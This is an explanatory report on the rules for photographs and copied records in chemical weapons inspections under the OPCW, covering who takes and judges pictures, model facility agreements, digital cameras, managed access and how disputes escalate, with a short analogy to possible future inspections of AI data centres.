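# Photographs and Copied Records in Chemical Weapons Inspections, and Equivalent Rules for AI Facilities

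## What happens on a chemical weapons inspection, and who represents each side?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states, which it calls States Parties. Members that owned chemical weapons agreed to destroy them, and to destroy or convert the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the treaty, and its staff, the Technical Secretariat, send inspectors to check that members comply.

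Many of those inspectors visit ordinary commercial chemical plants, because some of the chemicals used in weapons also have large civilian markets. The Convention expressly lets members make and use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine. Members therefore declare which sites handle the chemicals of concern and in what amounts, and inspectors visit some of those sites to check the declarations against what they find. The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a British government guide for firms that may be inspected, adds that the visits should deter cheating.

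Three lists, the Schedules, rank the chemicals. Schedule 1 holds substances with a history as weapons and almost no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals, and precursors from which a chemist could make them, that have limited commercial use. The chemicals in Schedule 3 also have a past in chemical warfare, but industry makes them in bulk. Plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals outside the Schedules also receive inspectors, because their equipment could produce toxic chemicals too. The British guide gives these thresholds and time limits:

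| Type of site | What opens it to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Records under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production | 24 hours before the team enters the country | No limit | Three previous years |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | Three previous years |
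| Schedule 3 | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Previous year |
| Other chemical production | More than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Previous year |

The inspection team may review the current year's records, up to the day of the visit, at every type of site. The team may use up to 24 more hours at the end to write down its findings.

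In Britain most inspections now fall in the last row. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records five inspections in 2025, three at producers of unscheduled organic chemicals and two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. Since 1997 there have been 93 inspections at producers of unscheduled organic chemicals, 48 at Schedule 2 sites and 8 at Schedule 3 sites.

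All of these are routine inspections. The OPCW picks the sites using an algorithm that weighs the apparent risk and the time since the last visit. The Convention also allows a challenge inspection, in which one member can demand a visit to any place in another member's territory at 12 hours' notice. According to the British guide, no member has ever asked for one.

In late 2026 the OPCW was missing about a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December. Neither article specifies whether the pause applies to plant inspections.

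### The two sides

Legally, an inspection is between the OPCW and the state whose site the team visits, called the inspected State Party. That state, rather than the company that runs the site, holds the rights and duties under the Convention. It acts through its National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW.

An inspection team usually has two to four people, or up to six when it plans to take samples. They are full-time OPCW staff with technical training. Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the rules for their work. It gives inspectors much the same immunities as diplomats and makes their papers inviolable. A state can object in advance to anyone on the OPCW's list of inspectors, but once it has notice of an inspection, it can no longer have a member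 of that team removed.

Escorts represent the inspected country. Britain usually sends two officials from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which houses its National Authority, and one technical adviser from Porton Down. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, but the escorts at most industrial sites come from a "Host Team" under the Department of Commerce, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*.

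Escorts have two jobs that can conflict. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an Indian National Authority training manual for escort officers, tells them to ensure that the inspection goes smoothly and satisfactorily, and also to protect the plant's confidential information and interests. The British guide lists the same two aims and adds a third, keeping the inspection team within the boundaries of the Convention. Escorts are therefore not neutral. Paragraph 41 of Part II gives the inspected State Party the right to have its people accompany the team, provided they do not delay or hinder it.

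The company's duties come from national law. A British firm that fails to keep adequate records, or denies the team sufficient access, risks prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. In the United States, the Bureau asks the company for its consent and seeks an administrative warrant if the company refuses. During the visit, company staff who know the plant act as host together with the escorts.

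### From the airport to the records room

An inspection of a British Schedule 2 site starts when the Director-General sends a notification giving the site, the inspectors and their time of arrival. The state has one hour to acknowledge it. The National Authority telephones the company straight away, and the company then has at least 48 hours before the team arrives at the site.

The team lands at one of six designated airports, where its leader hands the escorts the inspection mandate, the Director-General's written instruction to the team. The mandate names the state, the site and the inspectors, gives the type and aims of the inspection, and refers to a list of the equipment the team may use. The escorts check the document and its signature, then open the team's sealed bags and compare the contents with the list. They may exclude an item that does not match its description. The state must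 help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing.

For the rest of the visit, both sides base their arguments on the mandate. Paragraph 39 of Part II requires the team to follow it strictly and do nothing beyond it. At an industrial site, the aims are usually to verify that the declaration is accurate, that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, where the site handles scheduled chemicals, that none of them goes to a prohibited use. The host can contest a request that serves none of those aims. The mandate protects the inspectors too, since a host that accepts these aims has to offer some way of meeting them. In practice, much depends on who interprets the mandate. Under the American handbook, the leader of the escorts decides whether a request for access is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection, while under paragraph 45 of Part II the inspectors choose the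 items they inspect.

At the plant, the company uses maps to brief the team on the layout, activities and safety rules. The briefing may last up to three hours, though the UK National Authority finds that one hour is usually enough. It matters because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes to the OPCW, so the inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant and hear the company's account first. The United States does not count the briefing towards the 96 hours.

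The team then sets up in a room that it locks and seals whenever it leaves, agrees an inspection plan with the host and, if it wishes, takes a tour. During the physical inspection that follows, inspectors typically ask to see the plants that make or use declared chemicals, the control rooms, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment and disused buildings. They also visit the first-aid room, presumably because its medicines can indicate what the staff might breathe in. The host may use managed access, which means covering or removing sensitive items unrelated to the inspection.

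Paragraph 40 of Part II forbids inspectors to operate any facility. If they need to see an operation, such as a pump running or a tank emptying, they ask the plant's representative to have it done, and the representative must comply "to the extent possible". The same paragraph requires the team to avoid affecting the plant's safety or needlessly delaying its work, which suggests the ban exists because a visitor who turns the wrong valve could hurt people or ruin a batch. The inspectors therefore depend on the party they are checking to carry out operations, but they choose what to ask for and have the right to watch it happen. The Annex divides the work the same way for samples, which the host's staff take while inspectors watch, and for photographs.

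After the walk round, the team examines the records. For a Schedule 2 site the main task is a mass balance, which compares the amount of a chemical that the plant brought in or made with the amount that it used, sent out or still has in store. Suppose a plant started the year with an empty tank, bought 40 tonnes of a chemical, used 30, sold 6 and has 3 left. The missing tonne needs an explanation, which might be waste, a leak or a faulty meter. To do the sum, the team needs production logs, invoices, customs papers, stock counts and waste records, often straight from the company's accounting software. Without adequate records, the team cannot complete the sum or show that nobody diverted the chemical.

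All of this has to fit within 96 hours, unless both sides agree to more time. The team could work through the night, but it generally keeps to the plant's normal hours, so the usable time is much shorter. Inspections of Schedule 3 and other chemical production sites are limited to 24 hours, which leaves time for little more than a tour of the plants and a look at one year's figures.

### What travels back to The Hague

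The inspectors finish by writing their preliminary findings, which they must review with the host within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. The host reads a draft and can point out errors or business secrets. The team leader signs the final version, and the escorts' leader countersigns it. The OPCW's form has the words "Notice taken" above the countersignature, meaning the state confirms that it has seen the findings without accepting them. A list of any samples and copies leaving the site accompanies the document.

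After the inspection, the team leader reports to supervisors in The Hague and may change the report after talking to them. Part II gives the inspectors 10 days to prepare the final report, though the British guide gives the time as about two weeks. The inspected State Party can attach comments, and the report and comments go to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If the report contains uncertainties, the Director-General asks the state to clear them up. If they remain, or if the facts suggest a breach, the matter goes to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states.

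None of these people need to have been at the plant. With only the written report, they have the inspectors' description and the state's comments, and no way to tell which is more accurate. A photograph or a copied record lets them examine part of the evidence themselves. Under paragraph 51 of Part II, if the two sides cannot settle a question about an object or a building, the team can have it photographed, and the inspectors include the open question, the host's explanations and a copy of the picture in their report. If a company says a corrosion-resistant reactor is disused, for example, a picture of the cut pipes around it lets a chemist in The Hague weigh that explanation without relying on either side's description. The picture is weaker evidence about anything outside the frame, or about what the reactor did a month before.

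Such evidence is unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the team gives no pass or fail grade, and most discrepancies are minor, such as a wrong address or an outdated product code, which the company corrects in its next declaration. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five British inspections in 2025 ended without an unresolved issue. The serious outcome is what the OPCW calls an "uncertainty", which the team may record when missing records or refused access prevent it from confirming that a site is clean. These entries are very rare, and they attract attention because other member states read them as a sign that the inspected state is in breach. In these cases, officials most need evidence stronger than the accounts of the people who were there.

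No treaty yet sends inspectors to AI facilities, so any parallel is an inference from the chemical rules, but the difficulty would be much the same. An inspector in a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI systems, might watch a screen that lists which jobs are running on which chips. The list could change within minutes. Under a rule like paragraph 40, the operator's staff would call up the list. Officials in another city would decide weeks later whether the state had kept its promises, and they would need a record of the screen and some reason to believe it matched what the inspector saw.

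## Who takes the photographs, and who judges them?

The host's people take the photographs, and the inspectors decide whether each one matches their request. This rule is in paragraph 48 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex. It applies to every kind of inspection, unless the part of the Annex on a particular kind has a different rule.

### The four sentences of paragraph 48

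Paragraph 48 begins by giving inspectors the right to have photographs taken at their request by representatives of the state or of the site. The inspector names the subject, and an escort or a member of the plant's staff takes the picture. The paragraph does not qualify the host's duty to do this. By contrast, the duty to run a pump on request applies only "to the extent possible", and paragraph 30, on lending the team equipment from the site, has a similar qualification. Paragraph 48 also does not require inspectors to give a reason, although their mandate still confines them to the aims of the inspection.

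The host takes the photographs for the inspectors. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, an American government commentary, says this rule is meant to reduce the opportunities for photographs that have nothing to do with the inspection. An inspector with a camera in a chemical plant could record, even by accident, the layout of a reactor or production figures on a whiteboard in the background. A plant engineer knows which details are sensitive and can keep them out of the picture. The commentary also says there are no limits on what can be photographed, so on the American reading the host controls how a picture is taken but not its subject. This is one government's explanation of the finished text, not evidence of what the negotiators argued.

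The rule for samples is a little looser. The host's staff normally take those too, but paragraph 52 lets the team do it if the host has agreed in advance. Paragraph 48 has no such exception for photographs. One possible reason is that a photograph records everything in view, while a sample contains only the material collected. Paragraph 52 also requires the host to take samples in the inspectors' presence, which paragraph 48 does not require for photographs. In practice an inspector would surely stand next to the photographer, because a print can show a vessel clearly and still leave a reader in The Hague unable to tell which one it is, and only somebody who was there can vouch for that.

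The next provision covers equipment: "The capability to take instant development photographic prints shall be available." Instant film carries its own developing chemicals, so a finished print appears within seconds or minutes of exposure. Most other film at the time had to go to a darkroom. The team might have learned that a picture was too dark only after leaving the country, and undeveloped film would have left the plant before anyone could check what it showed. With an instant print, the inspector and the escort can compare the picture with the object on the spot. The provision requires only that the capability be available. It does not specify who brings the camera, and it does not ban other cameras.

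The inspection team then determines "whether photographs conform to those requested", and if they do not, the host must retake them. Without this rule, a host could meet every request with a picture taken from too far away, through lack of skill or to hide something. The wording of the request matters because the team judges the photographs against it. A team that asks for the tank from the left, with the outlet valve visible, can reject most pictures that would satisfy a request for "a picture of that tank".

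Paragraph 48 sets no limit on the number of retakes, but the time available limits them to some extent. At a site with a 24-hour inspection, every retake uses time that the team could have spent on the records. A host who photographs slowly and badly therefore still gains something, even though the inspectors decide whether each print is acceptable.

Finally, the team and the state each keep one copy of every photograph. With its copy, the state can check that the picture attached to the inspection report is the one its own people took and that nobody has cropped or altered it. The inspectors' copy stops the state from claiming later that the picture showed something else. Matching copies are good evidence that nobody changed a print afterwards, but not that the scene was honest. The host could have rolled a drum out of view a minute before the exposure, and the inspectors can catch that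 only by watching. The treaty's sentence on copies does not mention the company, so under the treaty the company has to rely on its government for one.

The four sentences give the host no general right to approve the result. The host takes the photographs and keeps its own copy. It has to protect sensitive information before each photograph is taken, by covering a display, choosing where the photographer stands, or arguing that the request falls outside the mandate. Once the print exists, the only question under paragraph 48 is whether it matches the request, and the inspectors decide that. If the escort then notices a recipe reflected in a glass panel, paragraph 48 doesn't allow the escort to withdraw the picture, though other rules control how the OPCW must mark and handle it.

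The commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site interprets paragraph 51 as allowing either the host or the inspectors to request photographs of disputed objects. A host whose explanation of an object is true has good reason to want a photograph that supports it.

### What the model agreements add

Paragraph 48 does not settle several practical matters, such as who supplies the camera and how two people each get a copy of a picture that exists only as one print. The OPCW and a state can settle these in a facility agreement, which covers a single site. The Convention requires such an agreement for every declared site where a state stores, destroys or once produced chemical weapons, and for every declared Schedule 1 facility. The agreements follow models approved by the Conference, the assembly of all member states. Under these models, the Convention prevails if an agreement is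 inconsistent with it.

Under the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Storage Facilities* (1999), the inspection team supplies one camera "of the instant development type", and the photographer takes two identical photographs "in numerical sequence". The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) has the same rule, except that the two photographs are to be taken "consecutively". Instant film normally yields one print for each exposure, so the second print comes from a second exposure, taken by the same person from the same place a moment later. The two prints are close enough to identical for a tank, but this method would be less satisfactory for a control-room display whose readings change every few seconds.

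Each side has some control over the photographs. The inspectors do not have to rely on the host's camera, because their own equipment stays in the custody of the Technical Secretariat, which must protect it against unauthorised alteration (paragraph 28 of Part II). The host can check the camera at the airport and then decides where it points. Limiting the team to one camera, with its pictures numbered in sequence, presumably also helps both sides notice a missing print, for example if the numbers run from 1 to 14 but there are only 13 prints.

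Both models also give the inspection team the right to a photographic record of the seals and tags it uses. Inspectors seal storage buildings so that a later team can tell whether anybody has removed weapons, and they tag the munitions they want sampled. According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a tagged munition may be sampled at the storage site or only later, at the plant that destroys it, so months could pass and different inspectors could be on duty. A photograph of the tag from the day it was attached gives them something to compare it with. The rule that the host's people take the pictures still applies, as neither model makes an exception for seals and tags.

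For commercial plants, the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) has no photography clause, so an inspector there can rely only on paragraph 48 and whatever the two sides have added. The model does include a blank table for the team's approved equipment. For each item, the state can enter a restriction, the reason for it, and an alternative way of meeting the inspection's needs, if the team requires one. The table gives safety and confidentiality as example reasons, so a state worried about trade secrets could presumably list the camera there. By contrast, the photography sections for weapons sites mention only safety and fire as grounds for objecting to a camera in a particular area.

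The United States wrote more detailed rules for its own sites. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement* and *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement* have almost identical sections on photographs. Either side may supply the single instant camera. If the inspectors bring it, they must keep it in their workspace or equipment store except when they carry it for a specific task. Nobody may take a personal camera to the site. The company gets a third copy of each photograph if it asks. All copies of a photograph carry signatures, a date, the same number, and the picture's location and subject.

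| Model agreement | Who supplies the camera | How the copies are made | Who judges the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, weapons storage | Inspection team | Two identical photographs in numerical sequence | Inspection team, under paragraph 48 |
| OPCW, weapons destruction | Inspection team | Two identical photographs, one straight after the other | Inspection team, under paragraph 48 |
| OPCW, Schedule 2 plants | No rule | No rule | Inspection team, under paragraph 48 |
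| United States, Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 | Either side | Identical photographs in sequence, with a copy for the company on request | Inspection team, and also the host |

Under the American models, the inspected State Party consults the company and then has the right to determine that the contents of a photograph "conform to the stated purpose". The inspection team has the right to decide whether the photograph is the one it asked for. The inspected State Party then destroys, in the inspectors' presence, any photograph that does not satisfy both sides.

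The American text bases the right on the Confidentiality Annex, the part of the Convention that protects secret information. The right can be defended as compatible with paragraph 48 because it is a separate test. Suppose the inspectors want a photograph of a valve, and the print also shows a page of batch records pinned up beside it. The inspectors are satisfied because the print shows the valve. The host can point out that the batch records have nothing to do with the stated purpose, and a second picture with a tighter frame satisfies both sides without losing any evidence.

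The American clause works less well when the host objects to the very thing the inspectors want to photograph. The host can then declare that the contents do not fit the purpose and destroy a print that matches the request exactly. This seems incompatible with paragraph 48, which makes the inspection team the judge of whether a photograph matches the request and gives each side a copy of *every* photograph. Since the Convention prevails over any facility agreement, the inspectors would have the better legal argument, but they would have to make it at the plant, with only hours left, to the people holding the camera. On balance, the clause seems to give the host real power, even if most uses of it would be harmless.

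It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because these are templates and the terms of a signed agreement may differ. They have blanks for the name of the site, and the Schedule 2 version is headed "Draft Facility Agreement".

### A picture of an unlabelled vessel

An invented case shows how the rules work together. Inspectors are visiting a Schedule 2 plant in a country whose facility agreement has no photography clause. Behind the reactor building they find a steel vessel, about as tall as a person, that has no number and is not on the site plan. An extra vessel could mean undeclared production, so they ask about it. The manager says that it used to hold rinse water and that nobody has touched it for years. The team would like the officials in The Hague to be able to judge this answer.

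The team leader asks the escort for a photograph of the whole vessel from its left side, showing the short pipe near the base and the metal plate bolted over the pipe's end, with an object for scale. The escort checks what else would be in the frame. A whiteboard on the wall behind the vessel shows the week's batch sizes, so the manager turns it round. This is the simplest form of managed access, and it has to happen before the photograph is taken.

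The inspection team decides whether a photograph conforms to its request, but the team leader may not take the photograph herself. Suppose a plant engineer uses the team's instant camera to photograph a vessel from the front. The flash leaves a white patch on the steel, and the pipe at the side is out of view. The manager thinks the print is good enough because it clearly shows an old tank, but the team rejects it because it doesn't show what they requested. The team leader then shows the engineer where to stand and asks for another photograph.

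This time the engineer moves round to the left, props a metre rule against the vessel and asks a colleague to hold a lamp so she doesn't need the flash. The print shows the pipe, the plate and the rule, and the team leader accepts it. The engineer then takes a second picture from the same spot. The team leader and the escort compare details in the two prints that would be hard to fake quickly: the number of bolts on the plate, a streak of rust below the pipe and the position of the rule. They agree that the prints match, and each side keeps one.

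A chemist in The Hague can now see that somebody has closed off the pipe, which fits the manager's story. The picture cannot show when that happened or whether the vessel is empty, though shiny new bolts on a rusty plate would be a reason to ask about the timing. To find out more, the team would need to look inside, take a sample or go through the maintenance records.

Under paragraph 48, each side keeps a copy of every photograph. Read literally, this includes a rejected photograph, even though only one print of it exists. Under the American models, the escort would destroy that print while the inspectors watched. The storage and destruction models avoid the problem differently. If the engineer takes two pictures at each attempt, a failed attempt leaves one bad print for each side. If no clause covers rejected prints, the team leader and the escort have to agree on what to do with them,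 and should do so before the first exposure. A spoiled print might still show something sensitive at its edge, and the company would not want an inspector to take it away without a record.

### Instant film and digital cameras

Instant film was an obvious choice when negotiators completed the treaty in 1992, but it has since become a niche product. Polaroid announced in February 2008 that it would stop making instant film and cameras, though other manufacturers had entered the market. The OPCW sends inspectors around the world and would have had good reason to move to digital cameras. Neither the Convention nor any of the model agreements shows whether it has done so, and this report does not establish when any change happened or whether it brought rules on memory cards, location data or deletion.

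Inspectors could bring a digital camera into a plant without any change to the Convention. Under paragraph 27 of Part II, the Technical Secretariat draws up a list of approved equipment and updates it as appropriate, and the Conference approves the list. A state cannot keep approved equipment off the site if the Secretariat has decided that it is necessary for the inspection and the equipment matches its description. The sentence about instant prints would still apply, so the team would have to be able to produce a print on the spot. A small portable printer would serve the purpose of that sentence, but whether it meets the wording is open to argument, because "instant development" describes something that happens to film.

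Allowing digital cameras at weapons sites would take more paperwork. The Convention requires the model agreements to allow for future technological developments, and the storage and destruction models each refer in one place to the team having "photographs or images taken", which sounds broad enough to include digital files. But the photography sections specify an instant camera. Under the OPCW's storage model, amending a section requires the Executive Council's approval and both parties' signatures. Authorised representatives of the two sides can change most attachments between themselves, and either side can withdraw its consent within four weeks. Adding a digital camera to the equipment attachment would not be enough, because the section prevails if the two are inconsistent.

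With a digital camera, both sides could have exact copies of the same exposure, so nobody would need to compare rust streaks on two prints. But the rule of one copy each would be much weaker, because either side could make a thousand more in a few seconds. Unlike with instant film, the two sides would also have to decide who keeps the memory card, which holds every picture from the visit, including the rejected ones. If the inspectors take it home, they leave with pictures that the host may believe no longer exist. If the host keeps it, the inspectors lose the original file and have to trust a copy that the host could have altered.

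A digital picture is harder to destroy than a print, which can be torn up in front of both sides. A deleted file usually stays on the memory card until something else overwrites it, and software can often recover it. An agreement that relied on destroying rejected pictures, as the American models do, would need either a method of wiping the card that both sides trusted or a rule that the card stays behind and the host destroys it.

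Location data is probably the smallest of these worries at a declared site. The storage model already has a space for the site's coordinates and lets inspectors confirm them with their own equipment. Recording the position and time in each file might help inspectors establish which vessel was photographed and when, provided that nobody could edit the data and the indoor signal was precise enough to distinguish neighboring vessels. A company might still worry if the data from fifty pictures could be combined into a map of its plant.

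The American ban on personal cameras was presumably meant for stand-alone cameras, which an inspector could leave at the hotel. Read literally today, it covers almost every phone.

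## When can the host refuse a photograph, and what happens if the two sides disagree?

Paragraph 48 gives the host no right to refuse a photograph, but other rules let it object to the camera, cover part of the scene, or argue that the subject lies outside the inspection. The host must usually offer the inspectors something in return, such as an explanation or another way of answering their question. If the two sides still disagree, nobody at the site can force the host to take the picture. The inspectors report the refusal, and officials in The Hague can raise it with the state.

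### Pictures outside the mandate

Paragraph 8 of the Confidentiality Annex, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, lets inspectors request only the information and data they need to fulfil their mandate. It also forbids them to record information that they come across incidentally and that has no bearing on compliance. A host could cite this rule to refuse a photograph of a wall chart of next year's sales targets, or to insist on clearing a customer list off a bench before anyone photographs the pump behind it.

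The two sides may disagree about what is relevant. Part II lets inspectors look at any records "they deem relevant", but in the United States the lead escort decides whether a request is reasonable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the compilation of American federal rules, lists photography among the activities allowed to an inspection team at a declared site, and also lets the team look at other parts of the site to clear up an ambiguity. An American escort can therefore contest a particular picture but has little basis for refusing all pictures.

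The United States also bars anyone from divulging technology covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, its export rules for military goods, to inspectors without government authorisation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The company has to tell the escorts which of its technology is covered, if it knows. The rule covers technical data about Schedule 1 chemicals, so inspectors could be barred from photographing a synthesis procedure pinned up beside a reactor, even though those chemicals are their main concern. The rule is in Part 716 of the regulations, which was still in force on 24 April 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*.

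### Safety and fire

Paragraph 43 of Part II requires inspectors to observe local safety regulations at any site. At weapons sites, under the OPCW's storage model and destruction model, the facility's representative may also object to photographic equipment in a particular area, building or structure if using it would break safety or fire regulations, given the chemicals stored there. An electronic flash in a store with flammable vapour would be an obvious case.

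After such an objection, the state must supply equipment that meets the regulations, if possible. If no camera is allowed, the state must give the team leader a written explanation and propose an alternative. The explanation and the team leader's comments go into the preliminary findings and, under the destruction model, also into the final inspection report.

This ground for refusal is narrow because it concerns the camera, not what it photographs. A host that can supply a safe camera can no longer object on this ground, and it cannot use the clause to protect a trade secret. However, the inspectors would be relying on a camera that had never been in the OPCW's custody. Both models let the team check that equipment routinely lent by the state is technically fit for the task, and the same check would make sense for a borrowed camera.

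Neither model defines a suitable alternative to a photograph. Both include a table in which the OPCW and the state can list areas where a piece of equipment is banned, the reason, and another way to meet the inspection's aims, so they can settle the matter well before anyone objects. A measurement could be one alternative. Both models require an inspector to sign each measurement, and the state's representative can certify it as accurate on the spot. If the two sides cannot resolve a difference in their results, each records its method and figure. A signed measurement is a good substitute for a photograph when checking a tank's size, but a poor one when checking whether someone has recently cut and rewelded a pipe.

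The models also have a broader safety clause that lets the state decline any activity it considers dangerous to the site, its staff or the inspectors. The state must then explain its reasons and *provide* another way of doing the task, which is slightly stronger than the duty to *propose* one in the photography clause. At a Schedule 2 plant, a host would have to rely on paragraph 43 and on any restrictions entered in its equipment table.

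### Managed access

The host has a broader basis for limiting photographs to protect commercial and military secrets. The Confidentiality Annex lets states take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they still demonstrate compliance. Inspectors must consider the host's proposals but do not have to accept them.

The Convention lists such measures in paragraph 48 of Part X of the Verification Annex, which governs challenge inspections. Part X has its own paragraph numbering, so this is different from any paragraph 48 elsewhere in the Annex.

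| Measure in Part X | Likely effect on a photograph |
|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | The papers never enter the frame |
| Covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers | The picture shows the position and outline but not the details |
| Logging off computers and turning off devices that display data | The picture shows a blank screen |
| Letting inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings | The host does not choose which buildings appear |
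| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Fewer inspectors can vouch for what the picture shows |
| Limiting sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present | None |

The UK National Authority offers companies almost the same list for ordinary inspections. It extends random choice to paperwork, so inspectors may pick a filing cabinet or a selection of documents. The company may redact unrelated confidential information.

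Under Part X, a host that gives less than full access must still make every reasonable effort to clear up the concern in some other way. If it covers an object, it must try to show that the object has nothing to do with the suspected breach. It might lift part of the cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may also take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach.

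The UK National Authority warns companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use will arouse suspicion and lead to more requests for information. The warning seems especially important for photographs, because a reader in The Hague sees only a sheet over a machine, without the explanation and perhaps the glimpse underneath that an inspector at the plant can get. A host that covers something would do well to have the reason recorded with the photograph.

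Under paragraph 48 of Part II, the host cannot withdraw a finished print. Part X gives the host some protection in challenge inspections, where inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. It does not specify who decides what is irrelevant, so the host and the inspectors could also disagree about a finished print.

### Cameras at the gates

In a challenge inspection, inspectors may themselves use cameras to record traffic leaving the site. Up to 108 hours (four and a half days) can pass between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. The host could use that time to remove things it wants to hide by lorry, so Part X requires a record of what leaves.

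The host must start this record no later than 12 hours after the team lands, by collecting information on all vehicles leaving the site by land, air or water. It may use traffic logs, photographs, video, or data from chemical detection equipment that the team provides. It may instead let one or more inspectors keep the logs and take the pictures independently.

The team must reach the site's perimeter within 36 hours of landing, or within 24 hours for most declared facilities. There it receives the host's record and takes over monitoring the exits. Inspectors identify the vehicle exits, keep their own logs, and take their own photographs and video of the exits and traffic. They may also go round the rest of the perimeter, under escort, to check that nothing is leaving elsewhere. The general rule that the host's people take the photographs does not apply here, because under paragraph 66 of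 Part II a specific rule for one type of inspection overrides a general one. Inspectors at the gates also threaten commercial secrets less than they would inside, since they must stay within a 50-metre band outside the perimeter.

The state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and need not start recording until 12 hours after the landing, so at least a full day could pass with no record. Inspectors may examine vehicles leaving the site, subject to managed access, but not people on foot or personal passenger cars. A video could therefore show an employee's car driving out without showing what was in the boot.

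### From an open question to the Executive Council

In an ordinary inspection, a dispute over a photograph may well begin with a question about an object. Under paragraph 51 of Part II, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspectors promptly ask the state's representative for clarification, and the representative must provide what is needed to remove the ambiguity during the inspection. If a question about an object or building remains, the host must, on request, have that object or building photographed to clarify its "nature and function". If the photograph does not settle the matter, the inspectors immediately notify the Technical Secretariat, whose headquarters Part II lets them contact throughout their stay. They include the question, the host's answers and the pictures in their report.

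The storage and destruction models require the same material in the preliminary findings. This helps the host because it can see how the inspectors have framed the question before they leave the country and attach a written reply.

Part II has a more exact procedure for disputes over interviews. Under paragraph 46, the state may object to a question put to staff if it considers the question irrelevant. If the team leader explains why it is relevant, the inspectors give the state the question in writing for a reply. They may record any refusal, and the reasons for it, in the part of the report on the state's cooperation.

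Photographs have no equivalent of the interview procedure. Paragraph 48 does not provide for an objection on grounds of relevance, so it does not require the team leader to justify the request or the host to reply in writing. If the host refuses, the team leader could still adapt the interview procedure and hand over a note stating the subject, the angle and the reason for the photograph. This would make it harder for the host to claim later that it had misunderstood the request.

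After the inspection, a dispute that the two sides have not settled goes through these stages:

| Deadline | What the inspectors or the OPCW do | What the inspected state can do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the inspection | Review the preliminary findings with the host | Correct errors and add comments |
| 10 days after the inspection | Complete the final report, including an account of the state's cooperation | Read the report and comment on it |
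| 30 days after the inspection | Submit the report and comments to the Director-General | Have its comments annexed to the report |
| No fixed deadline | The Director-General asks the state to clear up any uncertainty | Supply further explanation or evidence |
| "Without delay" if the uncertainty remains | The Director-General informs the Executive Council | Answer to the Council |

The Director-General must also approach the state if its cooperation falls short of the required standards, even if the report contains no uncertainty. A state could therefore have to explain a refused photograph even if the rest of the inspection went well. Inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations to the final report, so a team leader who thinks a refusal was reasonable cannot keep another inspector's doubts out of it.

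The OPCW's form for preliminary findings has a section for pending issues. According to the template reproduced by the UK National Authority, the team leader may tell the host how serious each issue seems, but the formal category is assigned later, in The Hague. One category, "issue requiring further attention", covers problems such as an undeclared plant or considerably inaccurate figures. A refused photograph would probably lead to the more serious category, "uncertainty", only if the inspectors could not check the point another way.

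The company has less say than its government. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security sends the company the final report and gives it at least seven working days to comment. The Bureau considers those comments "to the extent possible" when preparing its own. A company that refused a photograph for a good reason therefore depends on its government to defend the refusal in The Hague.

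Part X speeds this up for challenge inspections. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to The Hague, and the Director-General promptly passes it to the Executive Council, the inspected state and the state that demanded the inspection. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. The state that demanded the inspection may also send an observer, whom the team must keep informed. The observer can contact their embassy throughout the inspection, so their government could learn of a refused photograph the same day.

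### How much does a recorded refusal deter?

The Convention gives inspectors no power to punish a host that refuses a photograph. A company's own government may be able to punish it, and in Britain the threat of prosecution for denying access could make a reluctant manager cooperate. If the government supports the refusal, the company no longer faces that threat. The storage model refers disputes about the meaning of the agreement to the Convention's Article XIV on settling disputes, but that process could hardly finish before the inspectors left.

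Refusing therefore mainly harms the state's reputation. That is likely to deter an honest state, which gains little from protecting one company's secret if doing so brings a formal query from the Director-General. It is less likely to deter a state that is breaking the Convention, because a recorded refusal leaves room for an innocent explanation, unlike a clear photograph of a weapons plant. The record still gives other governments a reason to look harder, and perhaps to request a challenge inspection.

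Outsiders have little evidence of how often hosts refuse photographs. Part II makes inspection reports confidential, and the Confidentiality Annex bars the OPCW from publishing anything but general information from inspections unless the state concerned expressly consents. Governments do publish summaries, but these might leave out a picture that the host refused at first and took an hour later.

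### A refused picture of a control-room screen

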